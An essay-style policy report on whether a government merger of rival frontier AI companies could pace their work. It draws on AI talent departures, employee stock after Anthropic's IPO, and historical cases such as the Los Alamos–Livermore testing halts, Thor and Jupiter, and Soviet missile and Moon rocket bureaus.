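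Google's losses in the summer of 2026 were the most conspicuous. Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on its Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic the same week, according to Southern's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (2026). Shazeer had also quit in 2021, because Google wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build. Google later spent about $2.7 billion to bring him back from his start-up, and he stayed less than two years (钛媒体, *三天内连失两位传奇*, 2026).

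In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. Google's chief executive tried in several meetings to keep them, then invested in the new company and agreed to supply it with computing power, according to *只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026). Dean said that a small, well-funded team can now rent computing power that once only a giant like Google had. Discovery Loop's first project is to automate the improvement of its own machine learning algorithms, so the departure added another competitor in frontier research.

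The Chinese company DeepSeek is a useful test of the tournament argument because it keeps internal rivalry low. It sets no performance targets, and its staff rarely work overtime. Competitors still hired several of its main researchers. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) reports that one DeepSeek paper with nearly 300 authors marks ten core researchers as departed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls keeping the team together the company's biggest risk. Ten is a small share of 300, and the working conditions may have kept others from leaving, but they didn't stop competitors from making offers.

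Departures can slow one team and speed up another. Kahn (2026), in *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind*, noted that Google's AI laboratory was releasing models more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic. Meanwhile, the new employer gains the old one's knowledge. Researchers call the many choices behind a successful training run its "recipe". 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes how recipes spread through new hires and even job interviews, until the whole industry improves. A merger that let A, B and C share recipes freely would have the same effect faster.

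### What a merger would do to shares

Anthropic's IPO on November 19, 2026 shows how much employee stock a merger would have to replace. At the offer price of $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Holdings varied widely, and at least 400 early employees were worth $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day and another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings.

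Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees hold about 1.8 billion options and 1.1 billion other shares and awards, or roughly 550,000 per employee. A $10 fall in the share price after a rival's success would therefore cost the average employee about $5.5 million. One person among 5,300 can do little to move the price, but these holdings give the whole staff a reason to resent a delay that lets a rival get ahead. This resentment is a financial form of the enmity in the race model.

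Anthropic's plans show the same pressure. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as Anthropic telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. He also takes it to mean that the company won't slow frontier AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. A merger could meet that condition, at least within one country.

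Much would depend on how the government treated the shares. Confiscating them, as Ackerman proposes, would probably bring a constitutional challenge and give thousands of researchers a grievance on their first day. Buying them for cash would end each team's financial interest in beating the others, but it would also give people tens of millions of dollars and leave them little financial reason to stay.

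The government could instead exchange everyone's shares for equal claims on a common fund. If C's success now reduces the value of A's shares from 100 to 40, A's staff have a financial reason to worry about C. With a common fund, they would have the same wealth whichever team won. But if the fund grew with the program's technical progress, all three teams would want the director to go faster. A fixed payment for each year of service would avoid that, though it would be less attractive to people used to stock options. If the companies stayed on as contractors with publicly traded shares, most of the old rivalry would survive.

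Ordinary government salaries couldn't match what AI companies pay. A cabinet secretary earns about $250,000 a year, a sixth of OpenAI's average stock award. Contractors can pay more, but Congress limits how much of an employee's pay the government will reimburse, with possible exceptions for scientists and engineers.

A voluntary merger would also need the consent of the people who control the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) reports that a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, while an independent trust can choose most of the board. Employees get a separate class of stock with votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. A government that bought every ordinary share on the market would still not control Anthropic.

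### Credit and the right to leave

Researchers also compete to be first. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that recognition for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. A secret program could publish little, so its researchers would gain less from beating a rival to a result by a week. Outside employers would also find it harder to identify the best people, as in the last row of the table. But a few hundred colleagues inside the program would still know whose model had won, and the researchers who most wanted to publish might refuse to join.

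California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and a federal employee can resign. Secrecy rules could prevent former staff from using or describing what they had learned, but they would be hard to enforce against ideas in someone's head. Controlling computing power would be more effective. Dean's plan depends on renting many chips, and if the program controlled every large domestic cluster, a researcher who left would have nowhere in the country to train a frontier model. Foreign employers could still offer chips and money, and many of the researchers come from abroad.

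Closing off these exits would weaken the race, but researchers who want more caution also use them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their own companies. Such researchers have influence partly because competitors would readily hire them. A researcher who thinks B is skipping tests can now take a job at C, but after a merger both teams would have the same employer. The director could preserve some of that pressure by letting researchers change teams without their managers' permission, and by asking why if many leave the same team.

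## Could Washington pace its two rival nuclear weapons laboratories?

In the 1950s, only two laboratories designed American hydrogen bombs, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, so a physicist who did this work couldn't leave for a start-up. The federal government paid for both laboratories, and the University of California ran both under contract, but their designers still competed to design new warheads. This is the closest historical case to a merged AI program with rival teams. Presidents and Congress tried several times to hold both laboratories back.

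### Why the government paid for a rival

Los Alamos built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, President Truman ordered work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller, the hydrogen bomb's most persistent advocate, thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and campaigned for a second laboratory, with the Air Force's support. The main opponents of a second laboratory were Gordon Dean, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons work), and Robert Oppenheimer, who led its scientific advisers. According to *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), a history sympathetic to Livermore, Oppenheimer's committee recommended a hydrogen bomb test in October 1951 but still opposed further research on such weapons.

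Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, called the familiar story of Teller against a complacent Commission partisan and incomplete. The Commission also changed its mind partly because it could set up a second laboratory at little expense. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the university's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, was already building a large particle accelerator at an old naval air station in Livermore to make material for bombs. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in Colorado, and the Commission cancelled the accelerator in August 1952, which left the site available. Some young Berkeley physicists had also just done well on an experiment at a bomb test.

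The new laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 employees and a planned budget of $600,000. It was supposed to help Los Alamos, mainly by taking measurements. Its first bombs, in 1953 and 1954, exploded so weakly that onlookers called them "fizzles". Yet by 1954, as Niskanen might have predicted, it had become a rival to Los Alamos, with well over a thousand employees and a budget that had doubled in a year to $14 million.

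### How the two laboratories competed

In *Warhead politics* (1995), a dissertation supervised by Harvey Sapolsky, Francis asked why two laboratories with nearly identical missions developed such different strategies. Francis attributed the difference to a combination of the military's demand for warheads, an informal rule against duplicating the other laboratory's work, support for competition in Congress, and Livermore's position as the newcomer.

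The rule against duplication limited races to build the same warhead, since the government seldom wanted to pay both laboratories to finish it. But the rule also gave Livermore a reason to take bigger technical risks. If Los Alamos already had a sound design for a bomber's payload, Livermore had little to gain by offering a similar one. It needed a smaller, lighter or more unusual design, and a general or admiral who wanted it. In 1956 Teller promised the Navy a warhead light enough for a submarine-launched missile, while Los Alamos was more cautious. The Navy planned its Polaris missile around that promise, and Livermore's warhead went to sea in 1960.

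Francis thought the rivalry between the laboratories drove innovation as much as the contest with the Soviet Union did, according to Markoff's *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011). The two causes are hard to separate because Congress funded two laboratories out of fear of the Soviet Union.

Officials could also hear criticism of each laboratory from its rival. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that the best place to hear about problems with a big project at Livermore was Los Alamos. But such criticism could be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists advised against building the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, because they mistakenly thought it was unsafe.

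### The testing halt of 1958

Both laboratories needed to explode bombs to find out whether new designs worked. By 1957 many people around the world feared radioactive fallout from these tests, and President Eisenhower was considering a ban. That June, Lawrence, Teller and a colleague testified to Congress and then visited Eisenhower to argue that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs with little fallout (*Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, *Brotherhood of the Bomb*). They delayed a ban, but on August 22, 1958, Eisenhower announced that American testing would stop for a year from October 31 while diplomats negotiated with the Soviet Union.

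The laboratories responded with a rush of tests. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes it from the perspective of a former head of testing at Los Alamos. On the day of the announcement, an official telephoned both laboratories to ask what they could test before the deadline. The first plan for Nevada had up to nine small tests and seven safety tests. The laboratories carried out 37 between September 12 and October 30, or about three every four days, and sometimes swapped firing sites to save time. When the halt began at midnight, one last bomb still had not been fired.

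Eisenhower did keep some control during the rush. Los Alamos wanted to test a missile warhead in the Pacific, but on August 28 he ruled out any more tests there. The government's official list shows how the pause affected the total:

| Year | American nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 |
| 1958 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 |
| 1962 | 96 |

The United States averaged almost 37 tests a year from 1958 to 1962, more than in 1957. Many of the 1958 tests were tiny, and the laboratories might have done even more over the five years without a halt. But the count is little evidence that a pause announced in advance reduced testing over the whole period. A director who gave AI teams ten weeks' notice of a pause could expect a similar rush to start training runs.

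### What went on during the halt

Full-scale tests stopped completely, but production of existing designs continued. The American stockpile roughly tripled, from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to 22,200 in 1961. Designers also kept calculating, and the pause gave them time to re-examine some puzzling results.

Those results concerned what would happen if a plane crash set off the ordinary explosive inside a bomb at one point. A bomb is *one-point safe* if such a detonation causes no significant nuclear explosion. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) recounts how two Los Alamos designers found in June 1959 that the outcome could depend heavily on where the explosive was set off. Four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 might therefore be unsafe. The military halted some production and restricted how crews handled the weapons.

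Los Alamos couldn't test a bomb to settle the question, so it proposed experiments with too little plutonium or uranium for a nuclear explosion. Designers would start with an amount that couldn't react at all and increase it in small steps. Norris Bradbury, its director, insisted that President Eisenhower understand exactly what the laboratory's staff were doing. Eisenhower approved the plan on the understanding that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive.

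The first took place on January 12, 1960. Los Alamos carried out 35, and Livermore carried out fewer, in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much energy as 0.4 pounds of explosive. By April 1960 the laboratories had answered the most urgent safety questions. One weapon could be refitted with a safer design that Los Alamos had happened to test before the halt. Another had to wait until full testing resumed, because nobody knew how powerful its safer version would be.

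This part of the episode is the most useful for thinking about an AI pause. The halt in testing helped designers discover a danger, then made it harder to fix. It also required an exact limit on permitted experiments, which the president himself approved. Thorn and Westervelt, who both worked at Los Alamos, concluded that a country relying on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble without tests. But their account also shows that designers had put several weapons into service without understanding a serious flaw, at a time when tests were frequent.

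Livermore scientists made a similar argument for testing in the 1980s. In *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*, Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) argued that about a third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after entering service to deal with problems. Ray Kidder, another Livermore physicist, replied that most of these weapons had not been tested enough before entering service, often because of the 1958 halt. He thought the government could safely stop testing if it kept designs the laboratories had already tested thoroughly.

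### Two ways around a ban

The laboratories disagreed about which restrictions they could accept. In 1959 Livermore pressed for a treaty that would still allow some tests, particularly underground, where it had more experience. It also promoted Plowshare, a plan to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbors. Plowshare devices were much like bombs, so testing them would keep Livermore's designers in practice. Los Alamos preferred testing in the open air and felt that others were forcing it underground. Each laboratory therefore had reasons to favor rules that suited its own methods. AI teams would probably favor rules that suited theirs if a director limited one way of building models but not another.

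Officials also considered tests in space, which the proposed monitoring system might not detect. Plans from May 1959 put the cost at $185 million for tests at lower altitudes, or $320 million for a system to test more than 100,000 kilometers from Earth. Neither program took place during the halt.

Meanwhile, as the pause went on, it became harder to resume testing, at least in the Pacific. The Army had 1,000 people at the Pacific test site at the end of 1958 and 20 a year later. In August 1959 the government disbanded the group of scientists that had run the Pacific tests. Ogle thought this might have been the most damaging decision of the period. Some weapons specialists drifted into other fields, according to Time's *The Atom*. But the Commission never abandoned its Nevada site, as Time's *The Bomb Site* reported, and workers were busy there before testing resumed.

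The halt ended because the Soviet Union resumed testing on September 1, 1961. The Soviets set off 45 explosions in 65 days. President Kennedy ordered the laboratories to resume, and they held the first American test underground in Nevada on September 15. Tests in the Pacific did not resume until the following April. Nevada National Security Site's *NTS 50th Anniversary Newsletter* lists 62 tests in Nevada alone in 1962. The halt had lasted 34 months, although both laboratories had wanted some form of testing throughout.

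### Three decades underground

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. To win over the military chiefs, Kennedy promised to continue underground tests, maintain strong laboratories, stay ready to resume testing in the air, and improve the detection of foreign tests. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but didn't slow the laboratories much. The United States carried out 1,030 tests on its own, about 700 of them after the treaty.

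A president could have stopped those tests too. Jimmy Carter wanted a complete test ban in the late 1970s and negotiated over one with Britain and the Soviet Union. The ban would have restricted both rival laboratories, and in 1978 their directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, met Carter to argue against it together. Agnew later said that they had changed the president's mind. Carter also faced opposition from the military and worsening relations with the Soviet Union, so Agnew may have overstated their influence.

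### The halt of 1992 and what came with it

The next halt began after the Cold War ended. Testing was already declining, from 15 American tests in 1988 to seven in 1991, as the government cancelled new weapons. Russia and France had stopped testing. In September 1992 Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed at most 15 more for limited purposes, and then banned them from late 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush disliked these limits but signed the law, which was part of a spending bill he wanted. The last test, Divider, had taken place on September 23. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the test, counts 100 tests in the air and 828 underground in Nevada up to that date.

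President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never used the 15 permitted tests. The government instead built up *stockpile stewardship*, a program to keep existing warheads safe and working without exploding any. Scientists would take old warheads apart to check for aging, study their materials in experiments, and simulate explosions on supercomputers. Los Alamos got an X-ray machine to photograph mock bombs as they imploded. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser that eventually cost about $3.5 billion.

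The program had a planned budget of about $4.5 billion a year. Stephen Schwartz, then at the Brookings Institution, calculated that this was more, adjusted for inflation, than the country had spent on comparable work in an average year of the Cold War. Livermore had a budget of about $900 million and 7,200 full-time employees in 1996, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog organization. In 1995, a panel had suggested that Livermore gradually give up much of its nuclear weapons work, but Clinton decided to keep both laboratories.

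Clinton was then seeking a worldwide treaty banning all nuclear explosions, and the laboratory directors' support mattered in the Senate. In August 1995 he linked his support for the treaty to a well-funded stewardship program. The directors accepted this, though in 1999 they told senators they couldn't guarantee the program would work. The Senate rejected the treaty that October by 51 votes to 48, but the halt in testing continued.

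The laboratories also continued to work on warheads. They refurbished old designs and in 1997 began underground experiments that used plutonium but stopped short of a nuclear chain reaction. They greatly improved their simulations, but they built and proved entirely new designs much less often. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) complained that extending the life of old warheads exercised "only a limited set of critical skills", and that the laboratories would have to restore others. The institute wants a stronger nuclear arsenal, so it has reason to stress the loss, but its complaint fits the view that the halt slowed the development of new weapons even though the laboratories had plenty of money.

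### A contest to avoid testing

The laboratories competed again in the Reliable Replacement Warhead program, which Congress began funding for 2005. The program was meant to replace aging warheads with ones that would be easier to build and maintain, and that the laboratories could certify without a test explosion. Physics Today's *Labs compete to make new nuclear bomb* (2006) described it as a competition to design the country's first new nuclear bomb in two decades.

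In March 2007 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that now oversees the laboratories, chose Livermore's design over a Los Alamos design with more novel features. Livermore's design stayed closer to those tested before 1992, so officials were more confident that they could do without a new test. Livermore had become a serious rival by taking technical risks, but it won this competition by being cautious, because the government was rewarding caution. An AI program might similarly reward the team whose model needs the least new and poorly understood training.

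Congress stopped the project a few months later. It had provided about $70 million over three years, but it refused the $89 million that the agency wanted for 2008. Members said the administration should first explain what nuclear weapons the country needed. A study had found that the plutonium parts in most existing warheads should last at least 85 years, so replacing the warheads was less urgent. In September 2007, JASON, a panel of scientific advisers, found significant uncertainties in the new design, the Federation of American Scientists reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) listed other questions, including whether the replacement would cost less than extending the life of old warheads. President Obama ended the program in his first full budget, in 2009.

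Supporters had argued that old warheads would gradually drift from the tested designs as technicians replaced their parts, and might someday need testing. So the decision stopped a new design, but it didn't obviously make a future test less likely. It also cost the laboratories little, because even in 2007 the project received less than 1 percent of the agency's spending on weapons. They kept their other work and still hoped for new warheads. Leone (2020), in *LANL, LLNL Directors Won’t Say Who’d Own W93 Sea-Based Warhead*, reports that both directors hinted in 2020 that they would compete for another one, the W93. Los Alamos later got the job. The rivalry has softened, though. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that modern warheads are too complex for one laboratory to handle, and its staff help with the W87-1, a Livermore project.

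### What did the restraining?

The testing halts worked because both laboratories needed the president's approval to test. A useful test also required nuclear material, a remote site and hundreds of workers, and foreign instruments could often detect it, so neither laboratory could carry out a large test in secret. A halt stopped both on the same day, so neither fell behind the other by waiting. The president also didn't need to know a warhead's true cost or judge how carefully each laboratory worked, which avoided much of the trouble that Niskanen's sponsor has with a bureau's figures.

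Budgets did much less to slow the laboratories. Livermore grew rapidly even while its bombs were failing, and both laboratories stayed large after 1992. Congress did stop the replacement warhead by refusing to fund it, but that was a single project with its own budget line.

But presidents had the same control over testing from 1963 to 1992, when they allowed about 700 tests. The power to stop a team is not enough if the person who holds it wants the team to continue. Eisenhower halted testing in 1958 because he wanted an agreement with the Soviet Union and worried about public fear of fallout. Kennedy resumed testing after the Soviet Union did.

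The second halt had lasted nearly 33 years by August 2025, more than ten times as long as the first. The end of the Cold War probably explains most of the difference. It reduced the military's demand for new warheads before Congress acted, and Russia didn't return to full-scale testing as the Soviet Union had in 1961. Governments also wanted to preserve the worldwide test ban, which gave them another reason to hold back even though the treaty never took effect.

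The value of the stewardship money is harder to judge. It gave the laboratories important work that didn't require testing, and it made their directors less likely to campaign for a return to testing. The first halt had no comparable program, and testing resumed within three years. But the Soviet tests of 1961 would probably have ended that halt even if the laboratories had been content. After 1992 the laboratories had the funding and international tensions were also lower, so no one can say how long the halt would have lasted with only one of these. The money probably mattered most in the mid-1990s, when the directors' opposition could have hurt Clinton in the Senate.

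### Does any of this apply to AI?

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. One difference Gibbons discusses is how the harm happens. A president alone can order a nuclear attack, but an AI company releases a model to the public, and the harm comes later, when people misuse it. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, warns more generally that people in uncertain times choose historical stories with reassuring endings. The story of the two laboratories could be one of them, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

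This comparison is narrower than the ones Gibbons criticizes. It concerns how two teams of ambitious scientists behave when one government pays them both, which might be similar whatever they build. It doesn't depend on AI being as dangerous as a bomb, or dangerous in the same way. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) also argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than copying international nuclear agreements. But several differences between bombs and AI models affect how well a halt would work.

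A large bomb test shakes the ground, but a data center may look much the same whether it is training a model or serving customers. The director of an AI program would need records from inside the data centers to know that a team had stopped training. Computing power might play the role that test explosions played, but only if the director could see how the teams were using it.

Small experiments are also more informative in AI than in weapons design. Thorn and Westervelt wrote that their tiny nuclear experiments could contribute essentially nothing to the design of the most advanced bombs, because the crucial reactions start only after a much larger release of energy. AI researchers routinely use small training runs to predict the results of big ones. A ban on big runs would therefore leave them more useful work than the 1958 halt left weapons designers, and they could end it with a better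 plan for the next big run.

Demand for AI also differs from demand for warheads. The armed forces were the only customers for warheads, and by 1992 they needed few new kinds. AI has hundreds of millions of users, and businesses and agencies keep finding uses for better models. A merged AI program could afford to pay its researchers to study existing models instead of building new ones, as the stewardship program paid physicists to study old warheads. But it would have far more people asking for the next model.

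AI models also differ from warheads in that they can help design their successors. If a director paused large training runs for a year, the teams would still have their existing models, which already write much of the companies' code and do some of their research. Unless the director also limited that use, the teams could spend the year using those models to look for cheaper ways to train the next ones.

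## What happened when governments ran rival missile, space and reactor teams?

President Eisenhower could halt testing at both nuclear laboratories in 1958 because neither could set off a bomb without his approval. He had less success with two teams that were building almost the same missile. Soviet leaders had similar trouble with their missile and Moon rocket designers, and in wartime Germany rival groups of physicists divided up a small stock of uranium. In each case one government paid for all the teams, as it would in a merged AI program. These cases show how hard it can be for one funder to choose between teams, and when rivalry speeds up or delays the work.

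### Thor and Jupiter

In early 1955 a panel of scientists led by James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower to develop an intermediate-range missile. The Pentagon soon settled on a range of 1,500 miles, and both the Army and the Air Force wanted to build the missile. According to *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy* (Armacost, 1999), it did not clearly belong to either service because it resembled both an aircraft and a piece of artillery. The service that controlled it would also control more of the country's nuclear weapons.

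Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, proposed to pay for both the Air Force's missile, Thor, and the Army's, Jupiter, which the Army would at first develop with the Navy. Eisenhower agreed in December 1955, though "with some qualms", as he told Wilson in a letter (quoted in Deveraux 2021, *Whose Role is it Anyway*). He suspected that the services had already lost the months from August to November arguing over who would be in charge.

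Wilson had not said which service would operate the finished missile. Armacost explains that the Army therefore tried to get Jupiter ready as soon as possible and to delay any decision, while the Air Force wanted an early one. The Army had little military reason to race. When Eisenhower asked General Maxwell Taylor, the Army's chief of staff, what the Army would do with such a missile, Taylor admitted that it had no clear proposals yet.

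In November 1956 Wilson gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based missiles of this range and limited the Army to missiles with ranges up to 200 miles. The ruling left open which missile to build. The Navy left the project at about the same time to develop its own submarine missile, Polaris. The Army continued to develop Jupiter even though, according to its own *History* of the program, it could not use the weapon.

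Wilson tried to choose between Thor and Jupiter in the summer of 1957. National Security Council records show that Eisenhower approved a plan to combine them into a single program under the Air Force. A committee would recommend the final design, and in the meantime the Pentagon would suspend or cancel production of additional missiles. For a few weeks, one authority was holding back both teams. But Time reported that two of the committee's three members were the generals in charge of the Army's and the Air Force's missile work. The third was Wilson's assistant for missiles, William Holaday. According to the Army's *History*, the two sides produced thousands of pages of comparisons, and each thought its own missile was better. The committee missed its September deadline and was still deliberating on October 4, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

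Six days later Holaday told the National Security Council that it was too early for a clear choice, and Eisenhower approved continuing with both missiles until one of them had passed its tests. The Army's history calls Sputnik the "overriding factor" in that decision. Neil McElroy, who had just succeeded Wilson, ordered both missiles into production before the final tests were over. At the October meeting Eisenhower, who wanted missiles sooner, also asked whether officials were considering a "Manhattan District approach", a single special organization modeled on the Manhattan Project.

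Eisenhower kept both Thor and Jupiter even though he knew they duplicated each other. In February 1958 the chemist George Kistiakowsky told him that the two missiles were technically almost identical, that Thor was ahead in production and better tested, and that somebody ought to decide between them within a few months. The physicist Herbert York added that, apart from money, the biggest drawback of keeping both was the talent and attention the Air Force would devote to preparing to use two systems. Eisenhower replied that he deeply regretted not having put the missile program directly under the secretary of defense's office. He said feelings were now so intense that changes had become extremely difficult (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*). He left the decision to McElroy, and both missiles went into service, Thor in Britain and Jupiter in Italy and Turkey.

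Even the main difference between the two missiles disappeared. The Army had designed Jupiter to move by road so that it would be hard for an enemy to find. Armacost reports that in November 1958 the Air Force, which preferred fixed sites, told the Army to remove the equipment that made Jupiter mobile.

Two years later, Eisenhower recalled that the secretary of defense was supposed to pick one missile within six months but then asked for another year. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting* (1960), which records his recollection, also contains the best evidence that rival teams worked quickly. York reported that Thor and Jupiter had each taken about three years to become operational, compared with five and a half for the long-range Atlas and Titan missiles.

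The comparison is not quite fair, because a missile that flies 1,500 miles is easier to build than one that crosses an ocean. Jupiter's engineers could also reuse parts and experience from an earlier Army missile, Redstone. Deveraux cites the historian Gates Brown, who thinks competition improved the program, but also notes that it took money from other work. In 1957 nearly half of the Army's research and development budget went to missiles and nuclear weapons, and only 4.5 percent to new vehicles. The rivalry may have produced the missiles slightly sooner, but it certainly produced two when the president had wanted one, and some of the money for the second could have gone to Army trucks and tanks.

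### The Soviet missile bureaus

Soviet weapons came from state-owned design bureaus, each led by a chief designer, that often competed for the same order. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, compares this system to a market in which the state owned both the buyer and the sellers. Designers exaggerated what their weapons could do, promised to finish early, and warned that the Americans were ahead. The Military-Industrial Commission, which judged their proposals, sometimes approved several for the same purpose because its officials feared offending a designer's friends in the Communist Party.

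A Soviet leader could still choose between rival teams when he wanted to. In September 1964 Nikita Khrushchev watched flights of two competing missiles, Vladimir Chelomei's UR-200 and Mikhail Yangel's R-36, at the Baikonur launch site. He cancelled the UR-200, according to RussianSpaceWeb, although his son worked for Chelomei. By then he could judge the missiles by their flights, and some of the UR-200's test launches had failed.

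Khrushchev lost power a few weeks later, and his successor, Leonid Brezhnev, faced a harder version of the same choice. In the late 1960s Yangel and Chelomei both wanted to build the next generation of intercontinental missiles, and participants called the dispute the "little civil war". Yangel proposed an expensive missile with four warheads, in new silos strong enough to survive an attack. Chelomei offered to upgrade an existing missile that would fit in the silos the country already had. His plan would provide more missiles for the same money but protect them less well, so they would be most useful to a country that fired first. The two designers were also arguing about how to fight a nuclear war, and each had powerful supporters.

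Brezhnev summoned the two sides to his holiday home near Yalta in 1969 to settle the matter. Neither of the new missiles had flown, so he had only the designers' promises to compare, and he paid for both. Yangel's bureau developed the MR-UR-100 and a much heavier missile, the R-36M, while Chelomei's developed the UR-100N, a missile between those two in size. Missilery.info's *UR-100N UTTH strategic missile system with 15A35 missile* explains that Chelomei had hoped his missile would be cheap enough to replace both of Yangel's. But the leadership insisted on a heavy one as well.

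Siddiqi writes that this decision squandered billions of rubles. That may be a little harsh, since a country with several types of missile has less to fear from a hidden defect in one of them. But the MR-UR-100 and the UR-100N did much the same job, and each needed its own production, equipment and trained crews, the expense Kistiakowsky had warned Eisenhower about. And because Brezhnev funded both missiles, neither bureau had to wait for the other's money.

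The government had tried to make such choices easier. A 1966 decree told designers to circulate a detailed technical plan for each new weapon before they approached the top leaders. An official history credits the decree with cutting unnecessary expense, but the decree didn't prevent the little civil war, in which the top leaders took sides.

### The Soviet Moon rocket

Meanwhile, the same designers were trying to put a cosmonaut on the Moon with much less money. Sergei Korolev, whose rocket had launched Sputnik, won approval in 1960 for a huge new rocket that became the N1. He expected Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket engine designer, to supply its engines.

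Korolev and Glushko disagreed about fuel. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen, a combination that lifts more weight, but the oxygen has to stay colder than −183 °C. Glushko wanted two toxic liquids that ignite on contact and that crews could store in a rocket for long periods. The armed forces preferred Glushko's liquids because a missile fueled with them could stand ready to launch. He could therefore develop one type of engine and offer it for both missiles and the N1.

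In July 1962 a commission of scientists, engineers and officers under Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, spent two weeks on the choice of propellant. Korolev and Glushko each had calculations that favored his own choice. Glushko said oxygen was several times more expensive once the cost of cooling it was included. Korolev put the initial investment at 8.1 million rubles for his engines and 18.9 million for Glushko's. Each claimed the Americans were moving toward his choice. The commission voted unanimously for Korolev.

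Glushko then refused to build the engines. Khrushchev invited both men and their wives to his country house to make peace, but they did not reconcile. In principle Khrushchev, as leader of the Soviet Union, could give Glushko orders. But Glushko also made the engines for the country's nuclear missiles, and the military would keep paying him whether or not he helped Korolev. A team with a second customer inside the government could ignore the first customer's decision, even one made on good expert advice.

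The contract went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft engine designer whose bureau had never flown a rocket engine. Glushko's missile engines occupied most of the country's best test site, and Siddiqi reports that Kuznetsov's test facilities were meager and late. The program never built a stand for firing the N1's whole first stage on the ground, so the engineers first fired the complete stage when they launched the rocket. All four launches, in the late 1960s and early 1970s, ended in explosions.

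Korolev also had to share the money. The Strategic Missile Forces controlled most of the space budget and wanted missiles rather than a Moon landing, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Khrushchev did not approve the landing project until August 1964, three years after President Kennedy announced the American one. In January 1965 the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, said the country could not afford flights to the Moon. His successor, Andrei Grechko, refused to provide staff or money.

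The government nevertheless paid for a second Moon project, Chelomei's spacecraft, which would fly around the Moon without landing. In 1965 Korolev asked the government to stop Chelomei's work and put everything into the N1, partly to protect his near-monopoly on human spaceflight. That October the government cancelled Chelomei's spacecraft but kept his rocket, and told Korolev to build a new craft for it. The flight around the Moon and the landing remained separate programs with different rockets. NASA's *Challenge to Apollo*, a history also by Siddiqi, argues that this was probably not the most effective plan. The leadership wanted a success in time for the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution in November 1967, and a landing would have taken longer.

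Glushko kept attacking the N1. He and Chelomei proposed another giant rocket, the UR-700. In November 1967 a decree gave them a year to develop the idea further, although more than 500 organizations were already working on the N1. Siddiqi says the government dropped the UR-700 in 1968. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Glushko's team still test-fired the rocket's engine until July 1969, the month two Americans walked on the Moon.

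Loyalty could also waste time, and removing a rival didn't guarantee that the best design would win. In 1965 Korolev had to choose a guidance system for the new spacecraft. His own engineers had a lighter one, and they warned that the alternative, by his old friend Nikolai Pilyugin, might delay the project by two or three years. Korolev chose Pilyugin's because he felt bound by an unspoken agreement going back twenty years.

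The N1 project ended on May 21, 1974, while engineers were preparing the rocket for a fifth launch. A government decree replaced Vasily Mishin, who had led the work since Korolev's death in 1966, with Glushko (RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket*). The United States had finished its Moon landings by then, so the project had lost most of its purpose. Glushko immediately proposed a new family of giant rockets that would burn kerosene and liquid oxygen, the combination he had refused to work with twelve years earlier.

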